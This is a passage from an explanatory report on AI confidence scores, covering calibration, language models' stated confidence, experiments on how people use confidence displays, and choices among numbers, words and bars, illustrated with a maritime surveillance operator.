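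These corrections work only while the link between raw scores and accuracy stays the same. Nizri and colleagues divided their data at random, so the test days came from the same weather stations and years as the days they used for the correction. Their results don't show how the corrected forecaster would perform in another climate.

A change in the base rate is one way the surveillance system's confidence scores could stop matching how often it is right. It affects the scores for flags just as it affects the flags' predictive value. Scores corrected on one coast would be too high for flags on a coast with fewer smugglers, but developers who know the new base rate can recalculate them.

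Fog is harder to deal with, because a table made from clear-weather cases doesn't show how often a score of 90% is right in fog. If accuracy falls while the raw scores stay high, the corrected scores will also be too high. The developers can fix them only with cases recorded in fog. Until they have some, the display has to detect the unfamiliar conditions and warn the operator.

### How far language models' stated confidence can be trusted

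A language model can state its confidence as part of its answer, for example when it summarises the records on a vessel and gives a 95% probability that the owner is legitimate. These figures need the same tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories to answer questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a score above 90. In the "clean" condition, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct. When the evidence was "buried", 118 answers scored above 90, with an average confidence of 98.4%, and 81.4% were correct. Only five answers in the buried condition scored lower, and one of them was right. A low score from this model may therefore be a useful warning, but five answers are very few to judge by, and most of its errors came with high confidence.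 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely and was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident in the buried one.

Other models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured stated confidence on multiple-choice questions and found Brier scores from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, though consistently underconfident. Two models did better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better than older ones. A service can't correct every model's confidence scores with one rule. Subtracting 15 points from every stated confidence would roughly correct GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence on the first set of questions but worsen Claude Opus 4.6's calibration on the second.

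A model's confidence can also partly predict which open problems it will resolve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 after an audit and asked the model to resolve the other 87. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that in about 71% of pairs of one resolved and one unresolved problem, the resolved problem had the higher estimate. Such estimates are useful for deciding which problem to try first, but they would be weak grounds for accepting a particular answer without checking it. All three sets of results apply to particular models and tasks, so a service that changes its model or its task needs a new calibration table.

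### What bad scores do to the people who read them

The clearest evidence that unreliable confidence scores mislead people comes from an experiment that varied the AI's confidence but not its accuracy. In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people online and analysed the results of 80, excluding those who seemed inattentive or unable to do the task. In each of 100 trials, a participant steered two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which responded to the controls with less delay. The participant gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 4, saw the AI's answer and rating, and could then change their mind.

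The researchers built two versions of the AI from the answers of 100 earlier participants, and both versions were right 70% of the time. The good version used ratings from people whose confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well (AUROC of at least 0.65), while the poor version used ratings from people whose confidence did this barely better than chance (0.55 or less). The paper calls this difference confidence calibration, although AUROC measures discrimination.

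With good confidence ratings, 42.5% of changes were from a wrong answer to a right one and 11.0% were from right to wrong. With poor ratings, the shares were 28.4% and 25.6%. The paper describes these as shares of all changes, but they don't add up to 100%, as they should when there are only two possible answers, so they are more useful for comparing the groups than as exact rates. The poor ratings made the advice much less helpful and more harmful, although it was right just as often.

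Nguyen and colleagues also tried a rule that automatically accepted whichever answer had the higher confidence, the person's or the AI's. It was right 75.0% of the time with the good version and 70.5% with the poor one, which is hardly better than the AI alone. In a further analysis, the more accurate partner working alone did slightly better than the rule, and they conclude from this that poor confidence ratings hurt the team. The evidence for that difference is shaky, because the paper reports a test statistic of −1.15 with a probability below 0.001, and a statistic that small would normally not be significant.

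Operators might learn to correct bad scores as they gain experience. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. Participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, and decided from its confidence score whether it was right. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so looking harder was no help. Participants learned the correct answer immediately after each of 50 trials, and the AI was right half the time. Each group saw a different kind of score:

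| Scores | Typical score when right; when wrong | Best cutoff for accepting the answer | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73%; 27% | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88%; 50% | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50%; 12% | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27%; 73% | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were consistently too high or too low, and finished about as accurate as those with standard scores. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers early on, but only 19% by the end. Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn, meaning they were right in at most 60% of the last 20 trials. Under 15% failed in each of the other groups.

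Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model of how a person reads the score:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the AI's confidence

The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. Both change after each trial in proportion to the person's error. According to the fitted model, people first read a score of 50% as about a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end, those with the overconfident AI read the same score as about 13%. Participants who learned the reversed scores developed a negative w, so higher confidence made them trust an answer less. For those who did not learn, w ended near zero, so they had more or less stopped using the scores.

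Learning was easy in the experiment because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time. Even the standard scores were not strictly calibrated, since an answer scored about 70% was almost always right. The surveillance operator would learn more slowly, because fifty inspections at three hours each take 150 hours of boat time and she rarely finds out what an uninspected contact was. It would be unwise to rely on her experience to correct scores that the developers could have checked beforehand.

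### When calibrated scores conflict with the operator's own judgement

Even scores that are perfectly calibrated and discriminate well can lead a sensible operator to a worse decision than she could have made, because she combines the score with her own suspicion and calibration applies only to the score. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that such cases exist. In a version of the paper's smallest example set in the surveillance room, the displayed score is the probability that a flagged contact needs inspection, and the operator rates her own suspicion as low, medium or high before seeing the score. Each filled cell covers 100 contacts and gives the share that really need inspection.

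| Operator's suspicion | Score 23% | Score 32% | Score 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | – | – |
| Medium | 4% | 60% | – |
| High | 60% | 4% | 60% |

Each column averages to its score, so the system is perfectly calibrated. The operator's suspicion is also a sound guide on its own, since the share needing inspection rises from 4% to 32% and then 41% down the rows. With an action threshold of 10%, she should send the boat in the 60% cells and keep it in harbour in the 4% cells. But at a score of 32%, she should then send it when she is moderately suspicious and hold it when she is very suspicious, which no reasonable person would do without having seen the table.

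Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision maker rational if a rise in either confidence, with everything else unchanged, never makes them less willing to act. The best rational operator would send the boat to the 100 contacts in the middle of the bottom row. At the costs used earlier, 1 unit for a needless trip and 9 for a missed smuggler, she would lose 96 units on needless trips, compared with 36 if she ignored those contacts.

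Conflicts like this can arise because the operator knows things that the system does not, and its score averages over them. The remedy in the theory is *alignment*, which means that the chance of a contact needing inspection never falls when both the operator's confidence h and the system's confidence b stay the same or rise:

P(needs inspection | h, b) ≤ P(needs inspection | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

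Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that a rational person can reach the best decisions if this holds, and that the possible loss from a slight violation is correspondingly small. They also show that developers can produce alignment by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the display would then show 4% or 60%, and the operator could simply follow the number. But she would have to record her suspicion before seeing the score, and the developers would need enough past cases at each level of suspicion.

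The theorem doesn't show how often serious conflicts occur in practice, and the researchers who proved it describe their example as very stylised. Their follow-up paper, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), reports an experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their guess. The AI's scores were perfectly calibrated for the three main groups, but the researchers changed which cards people saw, which altered how well people's own confidence fitted the scores.

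When a participant's first guess was not the best one, people in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Alignment therefore seems to matter, but correcting the scores afterwards recovered only a small part of the difference. When the researchers recalibrated the scores to account for participants' own confidence, the largest alignment violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but the share of best guesses rose by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was weak when the first guess had been poor.

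Alignment could also make a system quicker to learn, as Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, argue. They measure learning by *regret*, the total loss a learner suffers compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. If |H| is the number of levels of human confidence, |B| the number of AI scores and T the number of decisions, then in the worst case regret grows at least as fast as

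√(|H| × |B| × T)

With four levels of suspicion and ten possible scores, the operator may have to learn what to do in 40 situations. If the scores are perfectly aligned, she needs only four cutoffs, one for each level of suspicion. A suitable learning method then keeps regret to the order of √(|H| × T × log T), regardless of how many different scores there are.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by running learning algorithms on data from earlier experiments, including the card game. The methods that assumed alignment did better on all but one data set, even though alignment was imperfect. The researchers did not test whether people also learn faster. The proof also assumes that the learner always finds out the right answer, but a surveillance operator does not find out when the boat stays in harbour.

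### Whether to alter the number to get better decisions

If people misread accurate confidence scores, a designer could display deliberately inaccurate ones that lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with four tasks, such as identifying the period of a painting or the city in a photograph. They had noticed that people changed their response only about half the time after receiving advice. They used these responses to model how people use advice, then calculated which displayed confidence would make the final answers most accurate. The resulting display kept the same recommended answer but exaggerated the confidence, so that even weak advice appeared with considerable confidence.

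The exaggerated scores improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks with American participants. British participants did two of the tasks, and their accuracy with exaggerated scores was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities than with unexaggerated scores.

The gains depended on the advice being more accurate than the people who received it. For paintings, the advice was 90% accurate and people working alone were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. In the researchers' simulations, the gain shrank from 3.1 points at 85% accuracy to 0.7 points at 75%. An exaggerated score could therefore do harm on a foggy night, when the surveillance system may be less accurate than the operator.

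Nizri and colleagues made a subtler change. They started from *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, in which people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The theory describes the perceived probability w(p) of a stated probability p as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

An earlier survey of Americans gave a fitted value of γ = 0.71, at which a stated 90% feels like about 79%. The researchers therefore reversed the formula to display a calibrated 79% as about 90%. They tested this on 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain, and 175 deciding whether to approve loans.

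Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the system's predictions. Adding the prospect-theory adjustment produced a significantly higher correlation between decisions and predictions than any other method in the rain task, and than all but one in the loan task. Reported trust did not change. The paper doesn't report whether following the predictions more closely led to better decisions.

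This adjustment would clash with the surveillance operator's written instructions, which are to compare the displayed number with the service's 10% threshold. A contact with a 12% chance of needing inspection would appear as 6%, because the formula is based on the assumption that a displayed 6% feels like 12%. If she followed her instructions, she would wrongly keep the boat in harbour.

Altered scores may also lose their effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual answers, so participants could not discover the exaggeration, and the study did not examine how people adapt over time. Li and Steyvers did give feedback, and their participants learned to discount overconfident scores within 50 trials. Operators who did the same would cancel out the benefit, and they might keep discounting scores even if the service later went back to unaltered ones.

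Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their altered scores can mislead users, and say that the method is not currently suitable for practical use. That seems right wherever people must justify their decisions afterwards. Recalibrating for the operator's own level of suspicion also changes the displayed number, but the service can check the result against its records. It can count how many contacts with that score and that level of suspicion needed inspection, and a deliberately exaggerated score would fail this check.

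## Deciding whether to show confidence for each case

A service that has checked its confidence scores still has to decide whether to show them to operators. A score beside every contact takes up screen space and attention, and in some experiments showing scores made no difference or did harm. The argument for showing them is that an overall figure applies equally to every flag, so it gives the operator no reason to accept one flag and reject another.

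### What a score for each case can add

Going by the overall 32% figure, the operator should send the boat to all 140 contacts flagged in the clear-weather trial, and 95 of those trips will be needless. Suppose the display also gives the probability that each flagged contact needs inspection, and the flags fall into two groups:

| Displayed probability | Flagged contacts | Need inspection | Harmless |
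|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| 43% | 100 | 43 | 57 |

She can then ignore the 40 contacts at 5%, which is below her 10% threshold. She avoids 38 needless trips but misses 2 smugglers, so her loss on flagged contacts falls from 95 units to 75 (57 + 2 × 9). Skipping these contacts also frees 120 hours of boat time.

If 6 of those 40 contacts had needed inspection instead of 2, the lower group would have been at 15%, still above the threshold. She would have sent the boat to both groups, and the scores would have helped only on nights with more flagged contacts than boats. The service can do this calculation from its trial records before anyone designs a display. If the scores would not have changed any decision, there is little reason to show them.

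A general warning can't replace showing confidence for each case. In the experiment reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 500 people considered using language models to look up health information. Telling them about the risks lowered their trust but didn't make them feel more confident about deciding when to rely on the models. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, again without becoming more confident in those decisions.

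### Pilots with an icing aid

The main evidence for showing confidence comes from pilots. Ice changes how an aircraft flies, but the change is hard to sense. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) noted that the icing sensors then in use mostly detected the build-up of ice rather than its effect on the aircraft. The correct response depends on where the ice is. If an iced wing stalls (loses lift), the pilot should lower the nose, but a stalled tailplane requires roughly the opposite. Acting on a wrong diagnosis can therefore make the stall worse.

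McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cockpit. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other 15 also had a display that showed continually updated information about the aid's confidence in its ability to do its task. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes it as a trend display, which showed the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

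The pilots with the trend display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and they were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working. The reversals suggest that the display helped by showing pilots when the aid's confidence was low, which gave them a reason to treat its diagnosis as a guess and try something else. Pilots who knew only the aid's average accuracy had no such warning.

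The experiment doesn't show whether the current level or the trend made the difference, because the same pilots saw both. The pilots also found out quickly whether an action had worked, because they could see whether the aircraft recovered. The surveillance operator rarely gets such feedback, so she might benefit less from the same kind of display.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) tested confidence scores on a task closer to hers. Their 41 students looked at simulated radar images for one second each and decided whether a target was present. An aid showed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that there was a target, which matched the actual share of images with targets. When the images were clear, the students reported a target in an average of 8.2 of 24 images at 25% confidence, 12.5 at 50% and 18.4 at 75%.

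Spain and Bliss warn that the scores had a drawback. When clear images had no target, participants wrongly reported one in 26% of them at the lowest confidence and 63% at the highest. This increase is less worrying because the higher rate applied to fewer images. Only 6 of the 24 images at 75% confidence had no target, so each person made about 4 false alarms, compared with about 5 at 25% confidence, where 18 images had no target. People also ought to accept weaker evidence of a target when a target is more likely.

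More worryingly, the aid's description changed how people responded to the same score. With poor images and 50% confidence, participants who believed the aid was advanced reported targets in 15.7 of 24 images, compared with 12.8 for those who believed it was obsolete. Sales material that exaggerates a system's abilities could therefore distort how operators use an accurate score.

### Better trust without better decisions

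An operator can respond sensibly to confidence scores without making better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 participants predicted whether a person's income was above $50,000 from eight facts, such as age and occupation. They completed 20 practice cases with feedback, then 40 test cases. In each test case, they made their own prediction, saw information about the AI and then chose whether to keep their answer or use the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

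Half the participants saw the AI's confidence, worded as "correct N times out of 10" for similar people. They used the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the other half used it about equally often at every confidence level. The same happened when participants had to decide whether to hand the case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. By the researchers' measure, showing the confidence scores improved trust calibration.

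The accuracy of the final answers did not change significantly. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and on average people were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. When the AI was very confident, people usually agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers. The cases in which it had low confidence were hard for people too, so their own judgement was no better.

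A simple formula shows what has to be true for the operator to gain from overruling low-confidence advice:

change in accuracy = q × (h − a)

Here q is the share of all cases in which she switches from the system's answer to her own, h is her accuracy in those cases, and a is the system's accuracy in the same cases. For example, low-confidence cases might make up a tenth of the total, with the system right in 55% of them. If she uses her own answers in these cases and is right in 70% of them, overall accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. If she is right in only 50%, it falls by half a point, no matter how well calibrated the confidence scores are.

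Zhang and colleagues tried to give people an advantage by hiding marital status from the AI and telling participants that they had done so. This did not help significantly either. The model's accuracy on a standard test set was 84% with marital status and 83% without it, so the extra fact may not have been much of an advantage. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

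*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem with a larger gap, where the AI was on average about 20 percentage points more accurate than people. The best rules for combining AI and human answers based on confidence were right 69.3% of the time, only 0.4 points more than the AI alone. Even after calibration, the confidence scores were too weak to identify the cases where people would do better.

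The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers in low-confidence cases. This raised human accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, and people most needed help, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not a significant improvement.

### The same display with better and worse classifiers

Whether confidence scores help may also depend on how good the system is. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people identify objects in 192 distorted photographs. Each person first chose one of 16 categories, then saw advice from an AI classifier and could change their answer. There were three classifiers, one less accurate than the average person, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Some participants saw the AI's confidence as shades of green across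 the 16 categories, while others saw only its top answer.

| Classifier compared with the average person | Effect of showing confidence on odds of a correct final answer | Effect on odds of switching after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Down 23% | Up 56% |
| About as accurate | No significant change | Up 41% |
| More accurate | Up 14% | Down 30% |

These are changes in odds, so the differences in accuracy are smaller than they may appear. If people were right 80% of the time without the display, a 14% rise in odds would take them to about 82%, and a 23% fall to about 75%.

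Showing confidence made people switch more often after advice from the worst classifier and less often after advice from the best. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the best classifier's scores helped people ignore it when it was unsure and they were not. Without scores, they may have trusted its good average performance too much. The worst classifier also had the worst-calibrated scores, so people may have followed confident mistakes. The experiment can't separate the effect of low accuracy from that of bad calibration.

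The shaded display showed the AI's second and third choices as well as its confidence. The other participants never saw those choices, so some of the gain with the best classifier could have come from them.

The surveillance system may do better than the operator in clear weather and worse in fog. A decision to show confidence should therefore apply only to particular conditions, and the display should be able to hide the score when those conditions no longer hold.

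### Confidence in language-model advice

When language models give advice, people often pay less attention to the stated confidence than to other information. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded 23 experienced trivia players in 24 matches. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer and then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised their answers. The teams cited agreement between the AI agents in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, and confidence scores in only 2.2%.

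Relying on confidence led to the right answer just 52.3% of the time. For example, one question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built the agents, so there was little reason to think their confidence scores were comparable, and the teams might have been wise to ignore them.

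The counts include only reasons the researcher could identify from the recordings, and the scores may have influenced people who never mentioned them. Every team also saw scores, so the study can't show how teams would have played without them.

In a fact-checking experiment, people reported using confidence more often, and their decisions varied with it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents as evidence. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones, but said they had considered the certainty in only 31% of decisions, while they cited the evidence in 67.8%.

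In this experiment, Warren and colleagues varied certainty independently of whether the verdict was correct, so following the score could not have improved participants' decisions. The documents were much more useful. Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and only 35.7% of the wrong ones. The experiment had just eight claims, so some of the difference in results between high and low certainty may also have come from differences between the claims.

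A confidence score can have less effect when operators know the system's overall accuracy or have seen its track record. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which percentage confidence had limited effects on reliance when people also knew the model's accuracy on test data. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, the same researchers found that people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the stated confidence. A surveillance operator whose last four flags all turned out to be fishermen may therefore reject the fifth, whatever its score.

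More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily help people find errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared scores for a language model's whole answer, for the relations within it and for individual tokens (words or parts of words). Token scores increased agreement with the AI but did not make people better at detecting its mistakes. Relation scores led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, but not to agree with the AI more often. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. An operator might similarly skip checking the radar track because the display already seems to show which parts of the assessment are doubtful.

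### Uncertainty in a planning agent's display

A system that proposes a plan can show more than its confidence. Researchers often divide what it can show into three levels of *agent transparency*. Level 1 covers what the system is doing and plans to do, level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds its predictions and uncertainty. If the surveillance system proposed a patrol route, level 1 would show the route, level 2 would add the reason for passing a certain headland, and level 3 would add the chance of reaching the contact before it landed.

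Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested these levels with an agent that recommended plans for unmanned vehicles. The National Academies committee reports that adding reasoning to the basic display raised correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection of its advice by 12%. Adding uncertainty information raised correct use by another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%.

The benefit of such a display depends on how often the agent gives bad advice. If these figures are percentage points and the agent is right 90% of the time, the gain from showing uncertainty would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 14 = 3.2 points. If it is right only half the time, the gain would be 8 points. These calculations assume that people would respond to both agents as they did in the experiment.

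Reviews of the wider research are favourable but less specific. The committee cites a 2022 review by Wickens and colleagues, which covered 15 studies of automation transparency and found significant support for transparency as a way to reduce the problems that arise when people lose track of what an automated system is doing. A 2016 review by Schaefer and colleagues found that information about reliability helps people calibrate their reliance. But the committee also found that transparency studies varied widely in the information they showed, so the general benefit is weak evidence that showing any particular score will help.

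### Effects on workload

The evidence on workload is mixed. Kunze and colleagues (2019) found that uncertainty information improved trust and helped people take over from an automated system, but the committee also lists their study as evidence that this information increases workload. The committee cites five other papers, including Mercado and colleagues', in which people did not feel that greater transparency increased their workload.

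Perceived workload can stay the same while decisions take longer. In Selcon's 1990 study, people took longer to decide when the confidence levels attached to recommendations were high. Perhaps it is harder to choose between several strong recommendations than between one strong and one weak. Endsley and Kiris (1994) also found that how a system showed confidence significantly affected decision time. Designers should therefore measure decision time as well as perceived workload.

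Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives one reason extra information sometimes fails to help. In a *data-limited* task, people perform badly because they lack information, so more of it can help. In a *resource-limited* task, they lack the attention or memory to use the information they already have. Price tested several confidence displays on people choosing a prescription drug plan, which involves comparing many features. The displays improved neither trust nor performance.

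The surveillance operator's work can change from one kind of task to the other within an hour. When there is one ambiguous contact on the screen, she needs more data and can consider what a score of 55% means. Another number beside each contact may only slow her down when she has twelve contacts and two radio calls waiting. She might then need the system to sort the contacts by score so she doesn't have to read every one.

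### Showing a cue only when trust seems wrong

Instead of showing confidence all the time, a system could intervene only when the operator seems to trust it too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020) proposed a rule for this, which Taylor sets out using three probabilities. P_auto is the chance that the system will do a task successfully, P_man is the chance that the person will do it successfully by hand, and P_trust is the person's own estimate of P_auto. The system gives a cue in either of these situations:

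Over-trust: P_trust > P_man and P_man > P_auto

Under-trust: P_trust < P_man and P_man < P_auto

Suppose fog reduces the surveillance system's accuracy to 63%, while the operator can classify 75% of contacts correctly from the radar track. If she behaves as though the system were 90% accurate, that counts as over-trust under the rule, and she gets a cue to check the track. If she thinks the system is 70% accurate, she is still overestimating it, but she gets no cue, because the rule covers only mistakes about who should do the task, and she already considers her own judgement better.

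Okamura and Yamada tested four kinds of cue, and according to Taylor, all of them improved trust calibration compared with no cue. Taylor also advises, based on their work, that a cue should be noticeable and point to the person's next possible action. "Check radar track" would therefore be better than a warning light that leaves the operator to work out what is wrong. The comparison with no cue doesn't show how well such cues would work compared with a score that is always on the screen.

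Pilots made a similar request when Taylor tried several indicators in a simulated dogfight flown by an automated system. One indicator showed whether the aircraft was in an offensive, neutral or defensive position. The pilots found it useful, but some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. Another showed the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, which was difficult to compute and would have had to be reliable to be useful.

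The rule has practical problems. The system can't observe P_trust directly, so it has to infer it from behaviour, such as how often the operator accepts a flag without opening the radar track. Taylor's project also considered heart rate and eye tracking. Developers need trials in fog to estimate P_auto in those conditions, and trials of operators working alone to estimate P_man. The rule also compares only success rates, so it doesn't account for the difference between a needless trip and a missed smuggler. It could favour whichever of the operator and the system is more accurate, even if that one made the more serious mistakes.

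### Conditions that favour showing confidence

Confidence scores for each case should be shown only if they are informative enough to improve the operator's decisions. If the operator has to compare scores from different systems, the same score must also mean the same thing in each system. Where the trial records show no gain from using the scores, the screen space would be better used for the radar track or the camera image.

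The operator also needs knowledge that the system lacks. For example, she may know that a certain crab boat often leaves its transponder off, which the system has never learned. The service can test how much such knowledge helps by having operators classify old contacts without the system's advice, then comparing their accuracy with the system's in each band of confidence scores. If operators are more accurate than the system in the low bands, showing the score can direct their attention to those cases. If they are less accurate there, showing it may encourage them to overrule the system when their own judgment is worse.

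The operator must have time to combine the score with that knowledge. In early findings reported by Storath (2022), pilots considering an AI aid for diverting a flight refused to calibrate their trust in the middle of an emergency and demanded a system guaranteed to be trustworthy. No designer can guarantee that, but the service can train operators on the scores beforehand so that they need only a simple rule during busy periods. The score must also change slowly enough to read. Taylor found that the dogfight system reassessed its situation several times a second, so the display had to slow the changes to a speed that pilots could follow.

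Finally, the operator needs a real option to reject the advice. If her orders are to send the boat to every flag, a low score may make her uneasy but can't change her decision. The score becomes more useful if she can also get a second look at the contact. Suppose a patrol aircraft can identify it with certainty, and using the aircraft counts as a loss of 0.3 units. With the loss values used earlier, the aircraft has a lower expected loss than either sending the boat straight away or leaving the contact alone when the chance that the contact needs inspection is between about 3% and 70%. In clear weather, a believable score of 55% would justify asking for the aircraft, while at 85% she should launch the boat at once.

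## Choosing numbers, words, bars or symbols

If the service decides to show the 55% score, it still has to choose how to display it. The display could print the number, show the word "medium", fill a bar to just over halfway or fade the contact's icon. Some of these forms are quicker to read and others keep more detail. Operators may also act differently depending on the form, even when the estimate is the same.

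### Five formats tested with pilots and students

Endsley and Kiris (1993) compared several formats in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*. The participants were 45 US Air Force pilots, who averaged about 2,100 flight hours, and 45 students. Each problem offered three options, which a simulated expert system (a program that applies rules taken from specialists) rated. Different groups saw the system's confidence in each option as a percentage, as high, medium or low, as bars like thermometers, or as ranks from 1 to 3. A control group saw the options without confidence information.

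Participants first looked at ten pictures of a cockpit display and chose which targets to attack. They then solved six written driving problems. In one, a driver who was running late and could afford only four gallons of fuel had to choose among three routes. The fastest needed 4.2 gallons and was rated 25%, while a slightly slower one needed 3.2 gallons and was rated 63%.

| Format | Mean decision time | Compared with the control |
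|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 14.7 seconds | No significant difference |
| Bars | 14.0 seconds | No significant difference |
| No confidence information (control) | 12.9 seconds | – |
| Ranks | 12.3 seconds | No significant difference |
| High, medium or low | 10.0 seconds | Significantly faster |

Only the categories differed significantly from the control, which gave no confidence information. Percentages were significantly slower than ranks, but the overall results don't show that they were slower than the control. Endsley and Kiris don't make this distinction clear in their discussion, where they advise designers to avoid percentages because of the extra time.

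The results also varied with the task and the person. Percentages and bars significantly slowed people down in the aircraft task but not in the driving task. Categories and ranks saved significant time in the driving task but not in the aircraft task. Categories also significantly sped up students but not pilots. The evidence that categories save time is therefore weakest for trained people doing operational work, such as the surveillance operator.

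Even the overall result is less certain than it looks. The analysis treated 1,425 decisions as independent, but they came from only 90 people, each of whom saw a single format. A few naturally slow people in one group could explain part of the difference.

No format changed which options people chose. In the aircraft task, students failed to pick the best option 42% of the time, compared with 23% for pilots. The students had no flying experience and could have followed the system's ratings, but those who saw the ratings chose no better than those who did not. Endsley and Kiris suggest that the students may not have trusted the system or cared about the outcome. They also question whether designers should show probabilities at all, given that no format improved decisions.

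### Where to put the boundaries between categories

Categories are quick to read because they leave out detail, but sometimes the operator needs that detail. In the experiments reported in *Displaying uncertainty*, display format made little difference to performance, but people did better with more specific information.

A badly placed boundary can hide a difference that matters to the decision. If "low" covers everything up to 30%, the surveillance operator can't tell a contact at 5%, which she should leave alone, from one at 25%, which is well above her 10% threshold. Boundaries are more useful where her best action changes. When the patrol aircraft is available, the losses used earlier put those points at about 3% and 70%, so "low" would mean leaving the contact alone, "medium" asking for the aircraft and "high" launching the boat.

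However, these boundaries move when the consequences of a decision change. A contact at 12% could be "medium" on a quiet night and "low" on a busy one, even with the same evidence. An operator who didn't know about the change might think the contact had become less suspicious. The display should therefore show the current boundaries beside the words.

### Options with similar probabilities

In 1990, Selcon tested probability labels on driving and navigation decisions. When the labels clearly separated the options, people decided faster and felt more confident, and their memory for the details of the problem did not suffer. When the probabilities were very close, people took longer, and according to Endsley and Kiris, who adapted their driving task from this study, they were slower than with no probabilities.

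The slowdown at high confidence levels mentioned earlier comes from the National Academies committee's account of this study. In the abstract, Selcon attributes the delay to small differences between the options and doesn't mention high values. Both accounts could describe the same trials, since options at 90% and 88% are both high and close together. But a designer who relied on the committee's account might not expect a delay with options at 44% and 42%.

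Suppose the surveillance operator has one boat and two contacts, scored 44% and 42%. She may spend a minute wondering what the 2-point difference means, although trial records based on a few hundred contacts couldn't establish a difference that small. If both contacts are labelled "medium", she can choose the closer one. Ranks would be misleading, because they would show 44% and 42% as 1 and 2, just as they would show 90% and 10%. The display could mark contacts as tied whenever the gap is smaller than the trial data can support, though none of these experiments tested this.

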